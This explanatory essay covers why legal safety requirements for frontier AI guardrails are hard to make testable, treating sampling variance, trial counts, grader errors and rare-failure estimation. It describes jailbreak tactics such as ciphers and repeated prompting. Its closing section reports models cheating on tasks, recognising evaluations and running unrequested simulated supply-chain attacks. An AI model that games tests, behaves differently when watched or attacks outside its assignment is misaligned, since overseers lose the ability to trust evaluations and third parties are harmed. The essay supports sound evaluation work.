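# Mandatory safety testing of frontier AI models and the difficulty of writing testable requirements for guardrails

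## What guardrails are and why a rule about them is hard to test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them and the size of the company. Governments and AI developers have proposed that frontier models pass safety tests before release, roughly as new cars must meet crash standards before sale. Some of the proposed tests assess what a model is capable of doing, while others assess how well its guardrails work. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from producing harmful output or taking harmful action.

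Guardrail tests are hard to write into law because guardrails fail at some rate in ordinary use and some users attack them on purpose. Legislators can easily vote for a rule such as "The model must not help anyone build a biological weapon," but no finite number of refusals proves that a model complies with it, because even one bad answer in a billion is a violation.

### How a request passes through a guarded model

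When a user asks a commercial chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, several guardrails may apply. First, the company may limit access by reserving its most capable version for customers whose identity it has checked, or by switching off certain functions for everyone else. Next, a safety classifier, which is a separate and smaller model, scores the request, and the system blocks it if the score is too high. Otherwise the request reaches the main model, which has had refusal training, meaning its developer trained it further on dangerous requests paired with refusals until a refusal became the likely response. Another classifier scores the answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. The company also monitors its logs and may close the account or retrain a classifier, but only after the user has the answer.

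Apart from the access limits, little of this is a rule in a programmer's sense. The main model contains no line of code that lists forbidden topics. Refusal training shifts probabilities, and a classifier produces a number that the company compares with a threshold it chooses. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, describes a trade-off in which a lower threshold lets fewer bad answers through but makes the system refuse more often, which makes it less useful to people. A guardrail's failure rate is the share of trials in which it lets through what it should stop. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, such as one from a microbiology student.

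Combining guardrails helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If refusal training and the output classifier each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their misses are independent, both miss one in a hundred. But a jailbreak (a prompting method that gets past a model's guardrails) may defeat both at once, for instance by putting the question and answer into a cipher, and the combined failure rate then rises back towards one in ten. Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which unlock a single harmful behaviour, to universal ones, which unlock a whole class.

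Test results also depend on whether the tester examines the full service or only the main model, which will usually do worse. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can run the model without classifiers, access limits or monitoring.

### Three sources of uncertain behaviour

A guarded model asked the same question twice may refuse once and answer once, usually because of sampling. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the decoder draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, in which the likeliest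 is drawn 87 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, 64 percent at 1 and 45 percent at 2. Each drawn token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, so if one run in twenty opens with "Sure" instead of "I can't", that run may go on to give a full answer.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that at temperature 1, responses to the same prompt flipped between refusing and complying at a mean rate of 19.4 percent. A tester who tried each prompt only once would have misclassified 7.6 percent of the prompts. Because responses are sampled, attackers can also repeat a prompt until it works, which takes no skill. If a prompt works one time in a hundred, the probability that at least one of a hundred independent attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

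An operator can switch sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the decoder always take the likeliest token. The flip rate in *The Instability of Safety* was still 7.8 percent at that setting, although one would expect identical outputs. The likely cause is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The post traces the problem to the way servers process many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference decides which one is chosen, and everything after it can differ. According to a summary of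 the post on OpenAI's community forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions on standard software, and only one after the company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the output.

The effect can be large enough to spoil a test. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models with sampling off on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared when they computed with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. They measured mathematics scores, not refusals, which might vary by a different amount. A law could make tests far more repeatable by requiring 32-bit arithmetic or software whose results don't depend on batch size, but the tests would run more slowly,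 and the tested system would not run quite like the one customers use. Hydari and Iqbal add that agents, which call tools and act on the results, also vary because web pages, databases and clocks change between runs, and no such setting removes that variation.

Even if engineers remove all of the randomness, so that the same input always produces the same output, the input space is still too large to search. Hydari and Iqbal count 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They are counting outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for inputs, and 20 tokens is a short prompt. A machine that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried only about 4 × 10²⁶. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but a tester cannot discard them because researchers have built working jailbreaks out of gibberish.

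A deterministic model is in effect a huge table with one fixed answer per prompt, and the tester sees only a few thousand rows. Determinism ensures that those rows will be the same tomorrow, but the tester still learns nothing about the others, and if one of them contains a jailbreak, it will work every time. Dobriban similarly notes in a footnote that setting the temperature to zero makes generation deterministic without making it correct.

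Car safety tests can rely on physics to generalize from one result. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Benchmarks* that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, so one test covers a whole range of speeds. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting a language model's answer to one prompt from its answer to a similar prompt.

### The "5 to 20 percent" finding

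*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for a statistical certificate for AI systems, puts the rate at which leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at 5 to 20 percent when the wording changes slightly. It cites the paper by Stanovsky and colleagues, which Perl co-wrote, but the experiment in that paper measured something slightly different and used less capable models.

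Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests, ten from each of 16 categories, from AIR-Bench, a public collection of 5,694 such requests based on government regulations and company policies. They worded each request in 20 ways, keeping its content the same but varying the letter case, separators and phrasing of the text around it ("Please assist me" instead of "I am in need of assistance"). Eleven models produced 35,200 responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged which of them were refusals, so each model got a safety score for each wording. The gap between a model's best and worst scores was at least 5 percent for most of the models and reached 20 percent for Mixtral 8x7B.

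So the figure is a difference between average scores. The share of requests whose outcome changes under some wording must be at least as large and may be much larger. For example, if a model answers ten requests under one wording and ten different ones under another, the averages are the same even though the outcome changes for twenty requests. Levy and Perl's version therefore understates the instability, if anything. But calling the models "leading" is an overstatement. They are open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, according to the paper, including Llama 3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and the description of the set-up mentions no safety classifiers around them. The paper first appeared in January 2025 and was last revised in August 2025 or later.

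The effect looks real, because 11 of the 45 pairs of wordings compared (about 24 percent) differed significantly for the median model, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. This figure is not the failure rate of a guarded frontier model in late 2026, but benchmark scores for such models still depend on the wording as well as the model. A pass mark of 95 percent is not very useful if changing the separator can move the score by five points.

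### Deterministic and statistical guarantees

A deterministic guarantee is a claim that a stated failure cannot occur for any input within a stated range, under stated assumptions. Such guarantees exist for some neural networks. Levy and Perl give the example of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks of about 300 neurons are small enough for a program to prove that certain errors never happen. The method becomes unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons and requires full access to the network's internals.

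Proof is difficult partly because of size, and also because it requires a formal definition of the failure. One can define an aircraft's wrong turn using distances and angles, but nobody has such a definition of "helps build a weapon". Deterministic guarantees are still possible for narrow parts of a guarded system. For example, a model with no network connection cannot send an email, whatever the prompt.

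A statistical guarantee is a claim that failures occur at no more than a stated rate, on a stated distribution of inputs, with a stated confidence. Dobriban shows how to guarantee a maximum rate for a system that refuses whenever a risk score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a company wants to refuse at most 5 percent of harmless requests. It collects 99 harmless requests from real users, scores the model's answers, and sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest score. One more request from the same source is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking, and only five of those places are above the threshold. The chance of a refusal is therefore at most 5 percent, and the company doesn't need to know how the model works internally. With a collection of dangerous requests, the same reasoning caps the failure rate instead.

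The guarantee holds only for requests from the same source as the test requests, and people who write jailbreaks deliberately search for inputs that make a guardrail fail. A guardrail that fails on 0.1 percent of ordinary dangerous requests may still fail every time on one carefully built prompt that somebody has posted online. Testers can hire attackers and include their prompts in the test, but the guarantee then covers only attackers with that level of skill and that much time.

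### What a testable requirement must state

For a test to settle whether a model meets a requirement, the requirement must state five things: the hazard; the input domain, meaning the inputs and conditions the safety claim covers; the pass mark, meaning the measured result a model must reach; the confidence with which the test must establish that result; and who scores the answers, and how. "The model shall not help build weapons" states the hazard vaguely and omits the rest. One possible rewrite follows, with invented details in italics where a real requirement would supply its own.

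> When testers ask the deployed service for help with *making or spreading the agents on list A*, it shall give *practically useful help* in no more than *1 in 1,000* trials. The trials shall cover *the languages and formats of schedule B* and include *attacks by ten specialists with 200 hours each*. The test shall establish this limit with *95 percent* confidence. *A panel appointed by the regulator* shall score the answers against *a published guide*. The service shall refuse no more than *2 percent* of *the harmless requests in schedule C*.

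| Element | What the legislator has to settle | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Which weapons, and what counts as help | A textbook fact about bacteria is help of a sort; a list of agents omits the ones nobody thought of |
| Input domain | Languages, length of conversation, tools, skill and time of attackers | A model can pass on single questions in English and fail in a long conversation in another language |
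| Pass mark | The highest tolerable failure rate, and the highest rate of false positives | With no limit on false positives, a model that refuses everything passes |
| Confidence | How sure the result must make the regulator | Together with the pass mark, it fixes the number of trials |
| Scoring | Who judges, against which guide, with what appeal | Errors by the judge limit how low a failure rate the test can detect |

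The pass mark is probably the blank that politicians will least want to fill, because writing "1 in 1,000" means publicly accepting one dangerous answer in a thousand. Levy and Perl argue that engineering alone cannot determine the acceptable failure probability or the input domain, and that an authority has to fix both before testing starts. The unit needs as much care as the number. A limit of one failure per thousand requests does little to stop a person prepared to ask a thousand times, so a legislator worried about determined attackers might prefer a limit per attacker.

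Scoring errors can determine whether a model passes a safety test. Suppose the judge scoring a model's answers wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless ones as dangerous. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent will then score about 1.1 percent and fail, mostly because of the judge's errors. Stanovsky and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which is the practical choice with 35,200 answers to read. A company about to lose a product launch would certainly ask how often that judge is wrong.

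### Why regulators leave the blanks open

A program that predicts loan defaults has a task, a known kind of input and a record of who defaulted, so two auditors with the same data should get the same result. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that none of this holds for a general-purpose model. The evaluation has no obvious target or natural limit to its scope, and independent evaluators cannot count on reproducing each other's results. They would mostly have regulators govern the uses of AI rather than the model itself.

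That seems right for hiring tools or legal drafting, but it is less persuasive for weapons, where the dangerous answer is much the same whichever product gives it. Wang and colleagues themselves allow rules aimed at the technology when rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. A short list of forbidden outputs also gives evaluators something definite to test for again, though it doesn't limit the ways a user can ask for them.

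The pace of change also makes these rules hard to write. An input domain drafted for chatbots that answer typed questions leaves out agents that run code for hours. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about legal thresholds based on training compute, which stay fixed while developers reach similar capability with less computing power. Developers also hold most of the information needed to draft a good rule, such as which attacks have worked and where the classifier thresholds are set.

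If a test is published, a developer can also train its model to refuse exactly the prompts in it, and may do so unintentionally if those prompts end up in the training data. Stanovsky and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which models succeed at a benchmark without having solved the task behind it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, reports that a rapidly growing number of researchers have concerns about using benchmarks to define what is safe, while the EU AI Act already relies on benchmarks in several key provisions. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing what the test covers but keeping the questions secret, as school examinations do. But a company that fails will want to see the questions, and it may have a decent legal case for seeing them.

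### Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules

A prescriptive rule specifies the method a company must use. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback", a method in which human ratings steer the training. An inspector can check whether a company has done this, but a company that has done it can still release a dangerous model. A performance-based rule specifies the result and lets the company choose the method. The rewritten weapons clause is a rule of this kind, and it works only once somebody has filled in every blank. A management-based rule requires the company to write and follow its own plan for managing the risk. The company fills in the blanks, and the inspector checks that the plan exists and that the company has followed it.

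Schuett and colleagues consider a related choice, how specific a requirement should be. Their spectrum runs from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as an order to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they provide less certainty and are more expensive to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, urgently building up regulators' capacity, and moving towards rules over time. They add that some requirements could be rules from the start.

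They base this on seven assumptions and say that anyone who rejects them might reasonably want more rules. The assumptions are that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at drafting detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

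Most of that is hard to dispute, but the assumptions about incentives and regulators' expertise create a problem when combined. If developers' interests diverge from the public's, and the regulator lacks the knowledge to notice, then each developer will decide in its own plan what "safe and secure" means. Close oversight would prevent this, but it takes capacity that Schuett and colleagues assume regulators do not yet have, which is why they call for building it urgently. Until that capacity exists, starting with principles is much the same as having a management-based rule with a weak inspector.

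## How much testing a stated failure rate requires

The maximum failure rate and confidence level that a legislator chooses determine the minimum number of trials a test needs. A trial is one request to the guarded model, with a verdict on whether the guardrails held. At 95% confidence, a limit of one failure in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, which any frontier developer can run. A limit of one in a billion requires about 3 billion. Both figures assume that the trials are independent, that the test requests resemble those the model will meet in use, and that the grader makes no mistakes. Real guardrail tests tend to violate all three assumptions.

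### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a guardrail fails in each trial with probability p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, a guardrail exactly at the limit should have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is −2.996/−0.01005, or about 298.1. When the limit p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the required number of trials n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

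| Highest tolerable failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95 percent confidence | For 99 percent confidence | Time at one trial per second (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 hours |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 35 days |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 95 years |

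Testers can run many trials at once, so the last column is not a serious obstacle for most of these rates, but grading may be. If a person needs two minutes to judge an answer, 3,000 answers take 100 hours and 3 million take 100,000 hours, which is more than 50 working years.

Researchers still use this old formula. *RubricWorld* (2026), a method for revising the instructions that AI graders follow, labels a claim "unsupported" if the sample is too small to prove it even with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to eight public test suites. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model refuses them all, the result shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.57 percent, or one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would still refuse all 520 prompts 59 percent of the time. The largest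 suite has 2,100 items, too few to establish a limit of 0.1 percent, and their multiple-choice format is a further limitation.

A zero-failure test requires the fewest trials, but it often rejects guardrails that meet the limit. With 2,995 trials and a limit of 0.1 percent, a guardrail whose failure rate is half the limit passes only 22 percent of the time. To pass three times in four, a guardrail needs a failure rate of about a tenth of the limit. A test that allows a few failures is fairer to developers but requires more trials. About 17,000 trials with at most ten failures give the regulator the same 95 percent confidence, and a guardrail at half the limit then passes about 77 percent of the time.

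The law also has to specify what happens after a failed test. If the developer can try again with fresh prompts, a guardrail whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each time and about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Requiring each new model to be safer than the last removes the need to choose an absolute limit, but it takes more testing. According to Kaur, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Showing that a single model's failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 prompts.

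The probability that a model is safe depends on both the test result and what the regulator believed beforehand, so 95 percent confidence does not mean a 95 percent probability of safety. Kaur considers a regulator trying to tell a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. If the regulator initially thought the two rates equally likely, the clean result only lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

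Kaur also shows how a regulator could set the standard of evidence by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the regulator starts from even odds, a test with no failures has to shift those odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 percent from half that rate then takes 915 prompts. The same comparison takes 9,204 prompts at 0.1 percent and 92,097 at 0.01 percent. This seems a better way to set the standard than using 95 percent out of habit, although somebody still has to defend the factor of 100 in public.

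### What aircraft software taught engineers about very low rates

The same arithmetic applies to flight-control software, because aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and a single failure is too little data for a good estimate.

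Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also checked whether testers could extrapolate from the drop in a program's failure rate as bugs are fixed. They used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent per input after the first bug fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

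Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, showing a median time to failure of a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer with a favourable prior opinion needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from that opinion. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts.

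A developer's good record can support such a belief, but only weakly. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, if a method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe releases, a developer's ninth would have a 90 percent probability of being safe. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and a new frontier model may have capabilities its predecessors lacked.

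Developers can't get by with less testing by measuring each guardrail's failure rate separately and multiplying the two, because one jailbreak may defeat both guardrails. Butler and Finelli reject the same argument for duplicate flight software, because nobody can verify by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

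Unlike flight software, a language model can be tested in short trials. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system used once a day but testable in a tenth of a second could be shown to meet the one-in-a-billion target after about 1.3 years of testing. They thought such slow systems were irrelevant to their subject, but a chatbot is closer to them than to an autopilot. Developers already process billions of requests a day, so a large company might be able to run 3 million trials, or even 3 billion.

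Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and found that cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, but that confidence then depended more on whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that checked each output. They also objected to readers who claimed they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which testing is useless. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence somebody is willing to pay for.

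Their 1993 paper also warns that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the damage it might do has no upper bound. Evidence from earlier trials therefore applies only to the version tested. This matters for AI because developers update their systems often. A law that lets a developer retrain a classifier after the test needs to specify when the count of trials restarts from zero.

### Related prompts count for less

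Test writers often produce prompts from templates, for example by changing only the substance named in a request. A guardrail that refuses one prompt from a template will probably refuse the others, so the others add little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a template. The result is called the effective sample size.

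Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, ten from each of 100 templates, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 prompts count as about 182 independent ones. If there are no failures, the test supports an upper limit of about 1.6 percent on the failure rate, compared with 0.3 percent for 1,000 independent prompts. If the correlation were 1, all ten prompts from a template would pass or fail together, and the test would amount to 100 trials. Kaur cautions that putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for the formal result.

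Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had produced a harmful response. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses. In what Kaur calls a preliminary review of nine such documents from frontier developers, one result gave exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none described the dependence between trials.

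### Repeated attempts

Attackers can repeat a prompt, and 100 independent tries with a 1 percent chance of success each give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A legislator may therefore want to set a limit on each attacker's overall chance of success and calculate the allowed failure rate per attempt from it. If a person making 1,000 attempts should have at most a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the failure rate per attempt has to be about one in 100,000. Establishing that rate takes about 300,000 trials with no failures.

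An average rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. With a failure rate of 0.1 percent, every prompt might get past the guardrail once in 1,000 attempts, or one prompt in 1,000 might get past it every time. A test that tries each prompt once cannot distinguish the two. In the first case, an attacker can succeed by repeating any prompt enough times, while in the second, repetition doesn't help, but anyone who finds a prompt that works can share it.

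In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found many prompts that occasionally produce harmful answers. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. When Llama-3.1-8B answered once with sampling off, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. Over 10,000 sampled answers, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. The figure for Phi-4 rose from 1 to 27 percent. Repetition also changed the ranking of the models, since Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request.

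Part of the rise may be due to errors by the grader, which was a language model. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, by chance, flag at least one answer for 63 percent of the requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. The general pattern is still believable, but the possibility of grading errors makes the 74 percent figure less certain.

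### Attackers choose their inputs

Like any statistical guarantee, the zero-failure bound covers only prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and attackers look for prompts it doesn't cover. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of the queries came from ordinary users, and regulators care about how benchmark prompts compare with real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow that comparison.

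Testers can hire specialists to attack the model, which changes what counts as a trial. If a specialist sends 100 prompts, choosing each one in light of the last answer, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial means starting over with a different person who has not seen the first one's notes. Suppose a requirement calls for attacks by ten specialists with 200 hours each, and all ten fail. The 95 percent upper bound on the share of similar specialists who would succeed is then 26 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent would take 299 specialists, all of whom fail, and almost 60,000 hours of work.

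Expert attacks are expensive, but one can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the experts succeed against a dangerous model than against an acceptable one. In Kaur's example, which uses invented rates, experts break the dangerous model 90 percent of the time and the acceptable one 10 percent of the time. An unsuccessful attack is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. Equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure if the dangerous model failed on one in 1,000 and the acceptable one on one in 2,000. If the experts instead broke the acceptable model 85 percent of the time, five unsuccessful attacks would provide less evidence than one in the first example.

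A regulator can partly check the experts' skill by having them first attack a model known to have the dangerous capability. If they cannot elicit the capability from that model, their failure to elicit it from the new one is very weak evidence that the new model is safe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Requiring laboratories to report that figure would add little work and make the test results much easier to interpret.

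### When graders make mistakes

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) illustrates how far graders can disagree. The experimenters sampled 100 answers to each of 50 requests and measured the share of requests with at least one successful answer. The share was 100 percent with a keyword grader, which looked for the absence of standard refusal phrases. It was 80 and 50 percent with two other automatic graders, and about 42 percent with manual inspection. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text containing words from the request. A model could therefore pass or fail the same limit depending on which grader the regulator named.

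False alarms are especially harmful in a zero-failure test. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a perfect model has only a 5 percent chance of passing 2,995 trials. People can correct this with fairly little work by reading every flagged answer, since a good model will have only a few.

Missed failures are more troublesome because they are among the thousands of answers that nobody flagged. If the grader catches only half of the dangerous answers, finding no failures in 2,995 trials supports a limit of 0.2 percent, not 0.1 percent. The tester can estimate the miss rate by mixing in answers that experts have already judged dangerous and counting how many the grader misses. Those planted answers should resemble the dangerous answers the tested model would give, which is hard to arrange when the model has never given one.

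### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Researchers have developed methods for estimating failure rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model would give the harmful answer to each query, even if it refuses every time in the test. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

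An invented example shows the pattern the forecasters rely on. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 produces a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the most dangerous in 100,000 once in ten. The forecasters fit a line to this pattern using the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to larger numbers of queries.

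Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts this accurate would help a developer decide whether to investigate further, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a legal limit, since a forecast of one in 10,000 might mean one in 1,000. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and these experiments simulated attackers who did not adapt.

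Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model will answer a single query harmfully. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal signals, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives an answer with probability 0.2 and the original gives it with probability 0.0001, the answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The average of these weighted counts estimates the original model's failure rate. The method generally matched brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

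They also used the technique to measure the effect of rewording. Grok-3, a model from xAI, rewrote each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that weren't designed as attacks. For one request, the most effective wording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. An estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict the probability for another. Angell and colleagues did predict the worst results among 70 percent of the rewrites using the other 30 percent. But they split the rewrites at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests, which made the task easier than predicting responses to new requests.

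Importance sampling requires the model's weights, which the developers of most frontier models keep secret, so a regulator would need access or would have to trust the developer's estimate. Angell and colleagues tested the method on small models that answer single questions without a separate reasoning stage. The method gives an estimate, whereas the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, a small sample may miss it, which would make the estimate too low.

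### False positives when harmful requests are rare

A developer that fails a test will be tempted to make its classifier stricter, which would also block more harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless.

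| Out of 1,000,000 requests | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Most blocks are wrongful because harmless requests are so common that 1 percent of them far outnumbers all the harmful ones, not because the classifier is bad. With a false-positive limit of 2 percent, the rule would permit about 200 wrongful blocks for every correct one. To make half of the blocks correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01 percent, and demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 harmless test requests with none blocked.

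Whether blocking 9,999 harmless requests to stop 99 harmful ones is acceptable depends on the hazard. It might be if the 99 were serious attempts to build a biological weapon, but hardly if they were requests for rude jokes. The share of requests that are harmful also matters, and only the developer is likely to know it. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 99 percent of this classifier's blocks would be correct.

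### Models that cheat or recognize a test

The statistics so far assume that the model has a fixed probability of failure. Recent models complicate this because their behaviour can depend on the test itself. METR, which measures AI capabilities, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. If a law required extra safeguards above 100 hours, whether this model needed them would depend only on the scoring rule. Running more trials would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what counts as a success.

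A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an OpenAI training run. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, trials without failures are weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers. If the model recognized a random fifth of the trials as tests, the tester could discard those and run about 3,800 trials instead of 2,995. But recognition is probably more common in tests that look artificial, and tests for the most serious hazards often look artificial because testers cannot stage the real events. A tester also cannot discard trials in which the model recognized the test but gave no sign of it.

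The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, obtained a much clearer number when it measured how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, during simulated cyber tasks. The Next Web reported in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that the model completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figure applies to the model without part of its guardrails.

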